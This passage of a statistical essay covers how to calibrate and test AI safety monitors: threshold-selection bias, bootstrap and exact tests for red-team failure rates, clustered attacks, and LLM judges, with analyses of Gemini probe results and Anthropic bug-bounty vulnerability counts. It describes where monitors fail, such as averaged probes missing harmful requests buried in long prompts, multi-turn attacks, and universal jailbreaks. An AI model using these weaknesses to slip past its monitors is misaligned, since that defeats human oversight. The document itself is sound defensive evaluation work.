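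*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) drew samples from a large database of real answers to a depression questionnaire. It chose the best cutoff in each sample and compared that cutoff's measured accuracy with the accuracy of the best cutoff in the whole database.

| Participants | Sensitivity too high by | Specificity too high by |
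|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points |

Nearly all the bias is in sensitivity, probably because depressed people are a minority of the participants. Sensitivity therefore varies more from sample to sample than specificity does, and picking the best-scoring threshold inflates it more. Harmful conversations are usually the minority in a monitor's evaluation data too, so the monitor's detection rate is probably inflated more than its specificity.

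Optimism falls in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. The true separation has a smooth peak at the best threshold, so moving the threshold a small distance $w$ away lowers the separation by an amount proportional to $w^2$. The random error in comparing the two thresholds comes only from the cases that score between them, and it is proportional to $\sqrt{w/n}$. The search can choose the worse threshold as long as the random gain is at least as large as the loss. The two are equal when $w$ is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, and the optimism is proportional to $w^2$, which gives the rate of $n^{-2/3}$. Five times as much data should therefore reduce the optimism by a factor of 2.9, in line with the drop from six points to two in the simulation by Leeflang and colleagues.

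A useless monitor's true separation has no peak, so the chosen threshold can fall anywhere in the range of scores. Its optimism falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, like ordinary sampling error. With 100 cases of each kind, its best separation averages 8.4 percentage points, and with 1,000 it averages 2.8. The critical value therefore needs correcting in large samples as much as in small ones, as in Lilliefors's test, even though the optimism in a good monitor's detection rate soon becomes small.

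### Removing the optimism

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and score it on another. The result is unbiased however many thresholds the developer tried, as long as nobody changes the threshold after seeing the result. It is also less precise, because fewer cases are left for scoring. If a developer with 100 harmful conversations holds out half of them, the typical error in a detection rate of 75% grows from 4.3 percentage points to 6.1. Fixing the threshold before seeing any data avoids this loss of precision, but the developer has to state clearly that they did this. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, complains that reviewers of diagnostic studies often take the presence of a threshold as proof that someone chose it in advance.

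Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The developer divides the cases into, say, five parts, chooses the threshold on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. If the developer also has to choose between several monitors, that choice must be made using only the four parts, usually through a second round of cross-validation within them. This is called nested cross-validation. Without the nesting, a developer who reports the best of 20 cross-validated results is again reporting a score inflated by selection. Nested cross-validation averages the scores of five slightly different thresholds, so it measures how well the whole procedure works on data like these, rather than how well the threshold finally deployed works.

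A bootstrap estimates the optimism directly. In each round, the computer draws cases from the data with replacement, finds the best threshold for the drawn cases, and scores that threshold on both the drawn cases and the original ones. Suppose one round of the ten-conversation example draws harmful scores of 47, 44, 44, 38 and 28 and benign scores of 35, 31, 31, 24 and 13. The best threshold is 36, which has a separation of 80 points on the drawn cases and 40 on the original ten conversations, so the optimism in this round is 40 points. The developer averages this difference over many rounds and subtracts it from the original result. Donnini and colleagues corrected a measure of predictive accuracy in this way, with 2,000 rounds. The method uses every case both to choose the threshold and to score it, but the drawn cases overlap heavily with the original ones, so it can underestimate the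 optimism when the search is extensive.

A permutation test shows only whether the monitor is better than chance. For each shuffle, the computer randomly reassigns the labels "harmful" and "benign" among the cases, searches for the best threshold again, and records how well it separates the two groups. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least as good a separation as the real labels, with 1 added to the numerator and denominator, as before.

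As in refitted simulation, the computer has to repeat on each artificial dataset everything the developer did to the real one. In the ten-conversation example, a shuffle reaches 40 points 48% of the time with a new search, but only 22% of the time if the developer keeps the threshold at 43. Skipping the search therefore makes the p-value too small and a useless monitor look more impressive. Forgetting to refit a bell curve makes the p-value too large instead, because fitting moves the curve towards the data and reduces the gap, while the search picks the threshold where the gap is largest.

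Corrected critical values and permutation tests correct the p-value but do not reduce the inflation in the detection rate. Chalkidou and colleagues write that nobody can calculate or correct the overestimated effect. That seems too pessimistic, because held-out data, cross-validation and the bootstrap all address it. Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross-validation*, found that a corrected test and cross-validation both had about the right false positive rate. For a monitor with plenty of harmful examples, held-out data are the best choice because they test the actual threshold. With only a few dozen examples, cross-validation or the bootstrap wastes less data.

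### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues, who developed the Gemini probes, searched over much more than a threshold. They trained each type of probe 100 times, each time with a different random seed, and picked the run with the lowest validation error. The seed sets the random numbers that training starts from, so a different seed gives a different probe. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

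The selected probe's validation error can be well below its true error. If 100 probes each had a true miss rate of 9%, their measured miss rates on the validation set's 483 short attacks would have a standard error of 1.3 points. If these errors were independent, the lowest measured miss rate would be only about 6%. Real probes make many of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. The effect also grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 100 independent results is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 2,500 is about 3.5.

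Kramár and colleagues also give the test error of the seed that did best on the test data, which they call the oracle. Anyone who chose and scored seeds on the same test data would have reported that error. The table gives it as a weighted test error for five of the ten designs.

| Probe | Median seed on validation data | Best seed on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected for further experiments) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
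| Best design from an automated search | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Plain attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Linear, averaged | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Averaged over all ten designs, the error is 4.9% for the median seed, 4.1% for the best seed on validation data and 2.8% for the oracle. Selecting the seed on the test data would have cut the reported error by about a third. It would also have made plain attention look better than the rolling attention probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred.

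The gap between 4.1% and 2.8% must be partly luck. The selected probe's false alarm rate on very long benign prompts was 1.23%, or ten of 812, so a few more or fewer false alarms would change it noticeably. But some seeds may really handle the test prompts better, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help to find them. The gap also reflects changed inputs, because the validation and test prompts deliberately came from different sources. A second test set would show how much of the oracle's advantage remains on new prompts.

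Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average, but by only 0.3 points for the median design, and it slightly raised the error for one linear probe. The choice of design mattered far more. With the median seed, the best design had an error of 2.7%, while the averaged linear probe had an error of 6.4%.

The automated search is a clearer example of validation gains shrinking on test data. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and scored them by validation error. That error fell sharply early on, and the researchers believe much of the drop came from random seeds that happened to score well on the weighted error. On test data, the resulting designs improved on the original attention probe by less than the validation results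 had suggested. One remedy was to train each design with several seeds before scoring it, so that a single lucky run had less influence.

The search validated designs on some long prompts that the main results use only for testing, which could favor the designs it found. Kramár and colleagues argue that the contamination was minor, since these designs also did well with a different model on 12 other classification datasets. They also drew the curves for combining a probe with a language model by trying thresholds directly on the test data. The lowest point on such a curve makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but with so few settings to tune, the bias is probably small compared with the wide error bars.

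Those error bars come from a bootstrap that repeats the selection. Each of its 20,000 rounds draws 100 artificial seeds from a smoothed version of the real results, which gives every seed a validation error and a test error. The round then picks the seed with the lowest validation error and records its test error. The smoothing is necessary because an ordinary bootstrap would pick the original winning seed in about 63% of rounds. The error bars show how much the reported error would change with a new set of 100 seeds. But the bootstrap keeps the evaluation prompts fixed, so the error bars for a probe on its own leave out the uncertainty from having only 812 long benign prompts or 918 short attacks in the test set.

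## Red-team and evaluation pass rates as a baseline

Many safety evaluations record only a pass or a failure for each trial, not a monitor score. An operator can still use them as a baseline and raise an alarm when the deployed model fails more often than it did in testing. The errors that affected the fitted bell curve also occur here, but in a simpler form, because the operator estimates only one number, the failure rate.

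Suppose the developer of the homework assistant runs 400 evaluation trials and the model fails 20 of them, perhaps by writing exam answers it should have refused. After launch, the operator grades 1,000 sampled conversations and wants an alarm if the failure rate has risen, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it hasn't. Assume the trials resemble real use, which is plausible for replayed student conversations but not for red-team attacks.

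### One alarm, three baselines

Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $m=400$ the number of evaluation trials and $n=1{,}000$ the number of deployment samples. Let $\hat p_E$ and $\hat p_D$ be the failure rates observed in evaluation and deployment. If trials are independent, the outcome of each trial has variance $p(1-p)$.

If the operator knows that $p$ is 5%, only the deployment sample has any random error:

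$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_D-p)=p(1-p)\,\frac1n$$

The standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points. An alarm set 1.645 standard deviations above 5% sounds at 62 failures and has the intended false alarm rate of about 5%.

In reality the 5% is an estimate from 400 separate trials, with a random error of its own, so the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_D-\hat p_E)=p(1-p)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

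Now suppose the operator computes the baseline from all 1,400 cases, perhaps because a dashboard keeps a running average. The pooled rate is $\hat p_P=(m\hat p_E+n\hat p_D)/(m+n)$. Subtracting it from $\hat p_D$ leaves $\frac{m}{m+n}(\hat p_D-\hat p_E)$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_D-\hat p_P)=p(1-p)\left(\frac1n-\frac1{m+n}\right)$$

The table shows what happens if the operator treats each baseline as the known true rate.

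| Baseline | Standard deviation of the difference | Actual level | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, known to be true | 0.69 points | 5% | 62 |
| 20 failures in 400 separate trials | 1.29 points | 19% | 62 |
| All 1,400 cases | 0.37 points | 0.1% | 102 |

The pooled baseline produces fewer false alarms than intended, as in Lilliefors's problem, because the data being judged also helped set the baseline, while the separate baseline produces more. Pooling also makes the alarm more likely to miss real problems. If the failure rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the pooled alarm would sound only about 43% of the time after an evaluation with 20 failures.

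With a separate baseline, grading more deployment conversations raises the false alarm rate, because the alarm reacts to smaller differences while the error in the baseline stays the same. With 10,000 conversations and the same 400 trials, the rate would be 37%.

Both mistakes have the same remedy, the ordinary two-sample test:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_D-\hat p_E}{\sqrt{\hat p_P(1-\hat p_P)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)}}$$

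The denominator includes the error in the baseline, which corrects both the 19% and the 0.1%. The pooled difference is the separate difference multiplied by $m/(m+n)$, and its correct standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so both differences give the same $z$. The alarm now sounds at 75 failures, and it would sound more than 99% of the time if the failure rate doubled. When there are many failures, $z$ approximately follows the standard normal curve, so no special table is needed.

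### Why nobody can tabulate the exact answer

With few failures the normal curve is a poor approximation, and a simulation like Lilliefors's can't supply one replacement for it. His table works for every normal distribution because the true mean and standard deviation cancel. A failure rate doesn't cancel. The number of failures is also a whole number, so the test can't reach exactly 5% at most rates. For 400 evaluation trials and 1,000 deployment samples, the two-sample test at a nominal 5% behaves roughly like this:

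| True failure rate | Actual level |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 4.7% |

Simulating from the estimated rate and re-estimating it each time gives an approximate answer, as it does for the gamma distribution. But exact methods exist, and Fay and Hunsberger (2019) review them in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*.

Fisher's exact test removes the unknown rate by fixing the total number of failures, $s$. If the rate hasn't changed, every set of $s$ cases among the 1,400 is equally likely to be the set of failures. The probability that at least $x$ of them fall in the deployment sample is

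$$P(X\ge x\mid s)=\sum_{j\ge x}\frac{\binom{n}{j}\binom{m}{s-j}}{\binom{m+n}{s}}$$

where $p$ does not appear. It has cancelled because any particular arrangement of $s$ failures has the same probability, $p^s(1-p)^{m+n-s}$. For 75 failures after 20 in 400 the p-value is about 5.7%, and for 77 it is about 4.4%, so Fisher's test is slightly more cautious than the two-sample test.

Unconditional tests don't fix the total number of failures. They compute the p-value at every possible shared failure rate and take the largest. This needs more computing but usually gives more power, because the p-value can take more distinct values when the total isn't fixed. Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test for speed and an unconditional test for power. If a guaranteed level isn't essential, they suggest the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result.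 For 75 failures, this version gives about 4.5%.

No method is perfect. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, one group has 5 successes in 9 cases and the other has 7 in 7, which gives an unconditional two-sided p-value of 0.0496. Adding one more case to the second group raises the p-value above 0.05, whether that case is a success or a failure. An operator whose alarm depends on one or two failures should therefore look at the p-value itself, not only at whether it crossed 0.05.

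### A limit for the next thousand cases

Operators often want to set the alarm threshold before the deployment data arrive. To do so, they need a predictive limit, which the count in the next 1,000 cases will exceed only 5% of the time if nothing changes.

One way to get it is to describe the uncertainty about the failure rate with a beta distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend starting from a uniform distribution over all rates, which after 20 failures and 380 passes becomes a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 381. Averaging the binomial distribution over it gives the beta-binomial distribution for the next count $Y$:

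$$P(Y=y)=\binom{n}{y}\frac{B(y+21,\;n-y+381)}{B(21,\,381)}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function. The upper 95% limit is about 75 failures, close to what the two-sample test requires.

Toxicologists have the same problem when they use control groups from earlier studies to check whether the untreated rats in a new study developed tumors at the usual rate. Menssen and Rathjens (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, tested the limits in common use, including the np-chart from factory quality control, which treats the historical rate as known. In their simulations, none of these limits controlled the false alarm rate.

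The np-chart also ignores real differences between studies. Menssen and Rathjens model these by giving each group its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, so that the variance of the count is

$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two cases in the same group. Even a small $\rho$ matters when groups are large. Suppose the homework assistant's failure rate varies naturally from month to month with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as it might around exams. Then $\rho$ is only 0.01, but the standard deviation of the number of failures in 1,000 cases from one month rises from 7 to 23. A month with 75 failures would be unremarkable.

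The operator can't estimate this variation from a single batch of 400 trials and needs several earlier batches. Menssen and Rathjens's best method is a refitted simulation that uses separate data for fitting and judging. It simulates both the earlier batches and the new one, re-estimates the rate and $\rho$ each time, and adjusts the limits until they have the right coverage.

### When another model grades the trials

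People rarely grade thousands of responses by hand. They use a language model as the judge instead, so they must also estimate its error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a tolerance $\alpha$. People grade a small set of responses to estimate how often the judge flags real failures ($\hat t$) and acceptable responses ($\hat f$). The judge alone then grades a much larger set.

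At a true failure rate of $\alpha$, the judge should flag a share $\hat a=\hat f+(\hat t-\hat f)\alpha$ of the larger set. The developer certifies the model at the 5% level only if the flagged share is below

$$\hat a-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n_J}+\alpha^2\frac{\hat t(1-\hat t)}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n_0}}$$

where $n_J$ is the size of the large set, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and acceptable responses that people graded. The last two terms under the root are the allowance for having estimated the judge's error rates.

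To see how large the allowance can be, suppose the judge flags 18 of 20 real failures and 8 of 380 acceptable responses, then grades 10,000 more. To pass at a 5% tolerance, a model's flagged share must be below 5.2%. Without the two extra terms, the limit would be 6.1%, and a model with a failure rate of exactly 5% would pass about 31% of the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the eight wrongly flagged responses, so having the judge grade another 10,000 would barely reduce it. Feng and colleagues find that their test beats using the human grades alone only if the judge is good enough.

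The measured pass rate also depends on the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges grade 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 44% of the variance of the overall result, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. The wording of the grading prompt on its own contributed less than 0.5%. In an experiment on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons, because the intervals narrowed around that one judge's verdicts as comparisons were added.

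An alarm should use the same judge before and after launch, so that the judge's general strictness largely cancels out of the comparison. If the operator upgrades the judge in between, the old trials need regrading.

### No failures at all

A model that passes all 400 trials has an observed failure rate of zero, so the usual error bar, 1.96 standard errors on each side, has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues give this collapse as one reason not to use normal-curve error bars for small evaluations. They found that even without this collapse, such 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

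The formula for the minimum number of calibration cases also gives an upper limit here. Setting the probability of no failures, $(1-p)^{400}$, to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/400}=0.75\%$$

so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.75%, or about three divided by the number of trials. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit, 0.74%.

An operator who takes zero as the true failure rate will raise an alarm at the first failure. But a model with a constant failure rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of passing all 400 trials, and then an 86% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 cases. An operator using Fisher's test would wait for nine failures, since the probability that all nine would fall among the 1,000 later cases by chance is about $(1000/1400)^9$, or 4.8%. That may be too long to wait if a single failure could do serious harm, so the operator should then investigate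 every failure, which doesn't require claiming that the rate has changed.

### Trials that share an attacker, a method or a template

All these calculations treat the 400 trials as independent, but red-team trials seldom are. One attacker makes many attempts, one attack method produces many variants, and one prompt template yields dozens of prompts that differ in a few words. If the model resists one trial in such a group, it will probably resist the others.

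With $V$ trials from each source, the variance of the failure rate is multiplied by the design effect, $1+(V-1)\rho$, as it was for the control groups of rats. If 20 attackers made 20 attempts each and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the 400 trials are equivalent to 138 independent ones. If the operator ignores this, the two-sample test has an actual level of about 14%, so clustering cancels most of the correction. In the extreme case where each attacker either always succeeds or always fails, 400 trials without a safety failure show only that 20 attackers were unsuccessful. The upper limit is then 13.9% of attackers instead of 0.75% of trials.

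Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems made by varying templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

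The standard correction, which the statistician Evan Miller recommended for language model evaluations in 2024, adds up how strongly results from the same source move together:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i\ne j}(y_{it}-\bar y)(y_{jt}-\bar y)}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is 1 if trial $i$ from source $t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the total number of trials. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software package for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. One can also resample whole sources. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also runs its comparison on two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. An operator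 could check an alarm's actual level in the same way.

Both corrections need many sources. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test falsely rejects 8% to 12% of the time. Qiu ran experiments with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. When 40 tasks came from two projects, resampling whole projects gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value only 53% of the time. With one project, coverage was zero because there was no other project to draw. A red-team exercise with three attackers has much the same problem.

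Qiu estimates $\rho$ from other data. Public results from ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict how much the score of a typical new one would vary when its tasks came from two or more projects. On GSM-Symbolic, widening the intervals using an estimate from 15 other questions restored their coverage to between 93% and 98%. A developer with records of past red-teaming could estimate $\rho$ for attackers and methods in the same way. Bowyer and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model to the clustered results. In their simulations it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, though they generated the simulated data from the same model.

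Repeating each prompt many times doesn't replace testing a wider range of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to a fixed question from the noise due to which questions the evaluation contains. Repetition reduces only the noise in the answers. According to Messing, OpenAI calculates the confidence intervals in its system cards by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and warns that this can make them too narrow. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models that estimate such sources of variance along with each question's difficulty.

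But sources don't always add error. If a developer runs the same fixed list of attack methods before and after an update, the differences between methods cancel. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. The ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when each draw contained a random selection of topics and difficulty levels, and 99% when the mix was fixed.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

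Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared their monitors by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid red-teamers found. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Their oldest system used separate monitors for prompts and responses, while its successor, the exchange classifier, reads each response together with its prompt.

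The table adds a one-sided 95% upper limit for each rate and a one-sided p-value for the comparison with the oldest system. Both calculations treat queries as independent.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 | Upper limit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 2.97 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.79 | 0.25 |
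| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 1.85 | 0.11 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 2.40 | 0.15 |

The p-value of 0.25 comes from the same conditioning as Fisher's test. Red-teamers found 15 vulnerabilities in the first two systems together, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability of two or fewer is

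$$0.755^{15}+15(0.245)(0.755)^{14}+105(0.245)^2(0.755)^{13}\approx0.25$$

The counts alone don't establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the older system could be half as vulnerable as the exchange classifier or many times more vulnerable. The interval is wide despite the hundreds of thousands of queries because precision depends on the number of vulnerabilities, and two is very few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate, the developer would need about 54 vulnerabilities in total, or roughly two million queries for each system.

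Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a p-value of about 0.045. That is some evidence of progress, but weaker evidence if an analyst chose this grouping after seeing the counts.

Queries aren't independent either. A red-teamer may send thousands while developing one idea, and a person who finds one weakness can often find a related one. On the older system, red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that worked on all eight questions. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Hours or people would be more natural units than queries, but one attack is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

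Even the number of queries depends partly on the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the program for something else. A stricter monitor pushes more users over that limit, which adds their queries to the count and can lower the vulnerability rate even if the monitor stops no additional attacks.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the measurements are valid and the rates refer to comparable goals, conditions and definitions of success. In their view, larger samples can't fix a comparison of rates that measure different things. For example, a model that fails 5% of the time per response fails about 40% of the time if the attacker gets ten independent responses and needs only one to succeed.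 Either figure could be reported as an attack success rate.

By this standard the four Anthropic systems are only partly comparable. The separate monitors guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the two later systems they also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the payments and gave red-teamers practice questions. Better-prepared attackers should find more vulnerabilities, so the later systems' low rates may understate the improvement. The new questions could also have been harder or easier to get answered than the ones they replaced.

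### What flagging known attacks says about new ones

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the share of known attacks that the first monitor flags is a chosen setting, like the 0.1% flag rate on WildChat. It predicts the share of new attacks flagged only to the extent that they resemble the known ones, and for that prediction the number of attack methods matters more than the number of examples.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples, 50 from each of 20 methods, and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 990 of them. The developer can reasonably expect a miss rate of about 1% on new variants of the known methods, but has only 20 precedents for a new method. In the most favorable case, every method has one typical score, the threshold lies just below the lowest of the 20, and the new method is exchangeable with them. Even then, the new method has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below the threshold,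 in which case most of its variants may get past the monitor. With 95% confidence, the developer can say only that fewer than 13.9% of such new methods would score below the threshold.

Cross-validation that leaves out one attack method at a time gives a more realistic estimate. If the monitor was also trained on these attacks, the omitted method has to be left out of training too. For one set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues used only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been training data. This tests the monitor on new people, but they may still use the same methods as the red-teamers in the training data.

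Such a split is easy to get wrong. Qiu first divided the GSM-Symbolic templates at random within each difficulty level, so that no template was in both parts. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions. Of the roughly 35 questions in the pilot part, between 28 and 37, depending on the split, also appeared in the other part. Attack methods are also often derived from one another, so a developer should group them by common origin before splitting.

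Even a careful split assumes that new attack methods arise much as the old ones did, whereas real attackers look for whatever the monitor misses. An attack on the two-stage system needs to get past only one of the two monitors. In the bounty program, no single attack got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. But expert red-teamers outside the program found universal attacks on the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

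## Data that differ from the calibration data

Every correction so far assumes that new benign cases resemble the calibration cases. In deployment, users send kinds of input absent from the calibration data, conversations depend on one another, operators test the same traffic repeatedly, and attackers adjust to the monitor. The resulting errors are often much larger than the error from treating a fitted threshold as exact.

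### Longer prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts, then measured errors on other kinds of input. They made long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests, for an average length of over 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Their benign multi-turn conversations are all about cybersecurity, so it is fair to compare them with short, benign security questions, which also resemble attacks.

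| Test set | Linear, averaged | Linear, moving average | Plain attention | Rolling attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, short security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| False alarms, multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
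| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Misses, long attacks | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% |

The averaged linear probe scores every token and takes the mean. One harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes that mean, so the probe missed nearly every long attack. The other linear probe uses the highest value of a moving average, so a longer text gives it more chances to cross the threshold. The homework monitor would also raise more false alarms in longer conversations. If it makes 20 independent checks per conversation, a threshold of 62.9 gives a false alarm rate of 1% per conversation. With 100 checks, the same threshold gives 4.9%.

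The two linear probes' similar error rates on short prompts did not indicate that longer inputs would increase misses for one and false alarms for the other.

Recalibrating on long benign prompts would restore the false alarm guarantee for long prompts, whichever probe the developer uses. It would not restore detection with the averaged probe, because that probe probably gives a long prompt almost the same score with or without a harmful request. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks would therefore also flag much of the benign traffic.

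A better probe, such as the rolling attention probe, helps more. It flagged ten of 812 long benign prompts. If its true rate were still the 0.7% measured on short prompts, ten or more flags would occur about 6% of the time, so its false alarm rate may not have changed. Training on long prompts also works. It cut the plain attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

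### Scores that depend on one another

Neighbouring conversations with the homework assistant may have similar scores because a whole class is working on the same assignment. Gleser and Moore (1983), in *The Effect of Dependence on Chi-Squared and Empiric Distribution Tests of Fit*, proved that this kind of positive dependence makes tests of fit, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with estimated parameters, reject a true null hypothesis too often. Zeimbekakis and colleagues used simulations to show the problem with applying the test to serially dependent data, both with a fully specified curve and with estimated parameters.

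The two cases differ in how much harm the dependence does. Suppose normal scores have a correlation of $r$ with the previous score, $r^2$ with the one before that, and so on. In large samples, the variance of the scaled gap at the median is

$$\text{known curve: }\ \frac14+\frac1\pi\sum_{k\ge1}\arcsin(r^k)\qquad\text{fitted curve: }\ \frac14-\frac1{2\pi}+\frac1\pi\sum_{k\ge1}\big[\arcsin(r^k)-r^k\big]$$

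Related scores tend to be too high or too low together. This shifts the sample mean, and a fitted curve shifts with it, which accounts for the $-r^k$ term. When $r$ is small, the bracket is close to zero.

| Correlation between neighbors | Spread, known curve | Spread, fitted curve | Block bootstrap level, n = 100 | Block bootstrap level, n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5.5% | 4.8% |
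| 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| 0.92 | 2.10 | 0.62 | 17.1% | 12.2% |

At a correlation of 0.38, Lilliefors's critical values are still nearly right. At 0.71, a nominal 5% test against a known curve rejects at least 19% of the time, because the gap at the median alone exceeds the critical value that often. At 0.92, Lilliefors's test rejects at least 15% of the time.

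For dependent data with estimated parameters, Zeimbekakis and colleagues propose a semiparametric bootstrap. It estimates both the dependence and the curve, simulates series that have both, and allows for the uncertainty in both estimates. The result is unreliable if the assumed form of dependence is far from the truth. Chandy and colleagues avoid that assumption by resampling blocks of neighboring scores. The last two columns of the table give their simulated levels at a nominal 5%. They recommend at least 400 observations for moderate dependence. In a test of whether four years of daily stock returns followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bootstrap that ignored dependence gave a p-value of 0.014, and the block bootstrap gave 0.061.

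When a threshold is taken from ranked scores, dependence between the scores hardly changes the average false alarm rate, but it makes the rate for any one threshold less certain. If a threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate using 1,000 independent scores, the actual rate typically differs from 1% by about 30% of the target. If high benign scores come in groups of five from the same user, the typical error is about 70%. Red-team successes often come in similar groups, from the same attacker.

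### Tests repeated every night or every message

An operator who tests each night's traffic at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false rejection in 30 normal, independent nights. Testing a growing dataset repeatedly also raises the chance of a false rejection, but more slowly because the tests share data. With ten equally spaced tests at a nominal 5%, the chance is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

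Sequential tests allow for this. Many use e-values, which are nonnegative numbers calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time. An e-process is a running series of e-values, and one way to build it is to multiply together how much more likely each observation is under the alternative than under the null. Ville's inequality then covers every look at once:

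$$P(M_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{ for any } t)\le\alpha$$

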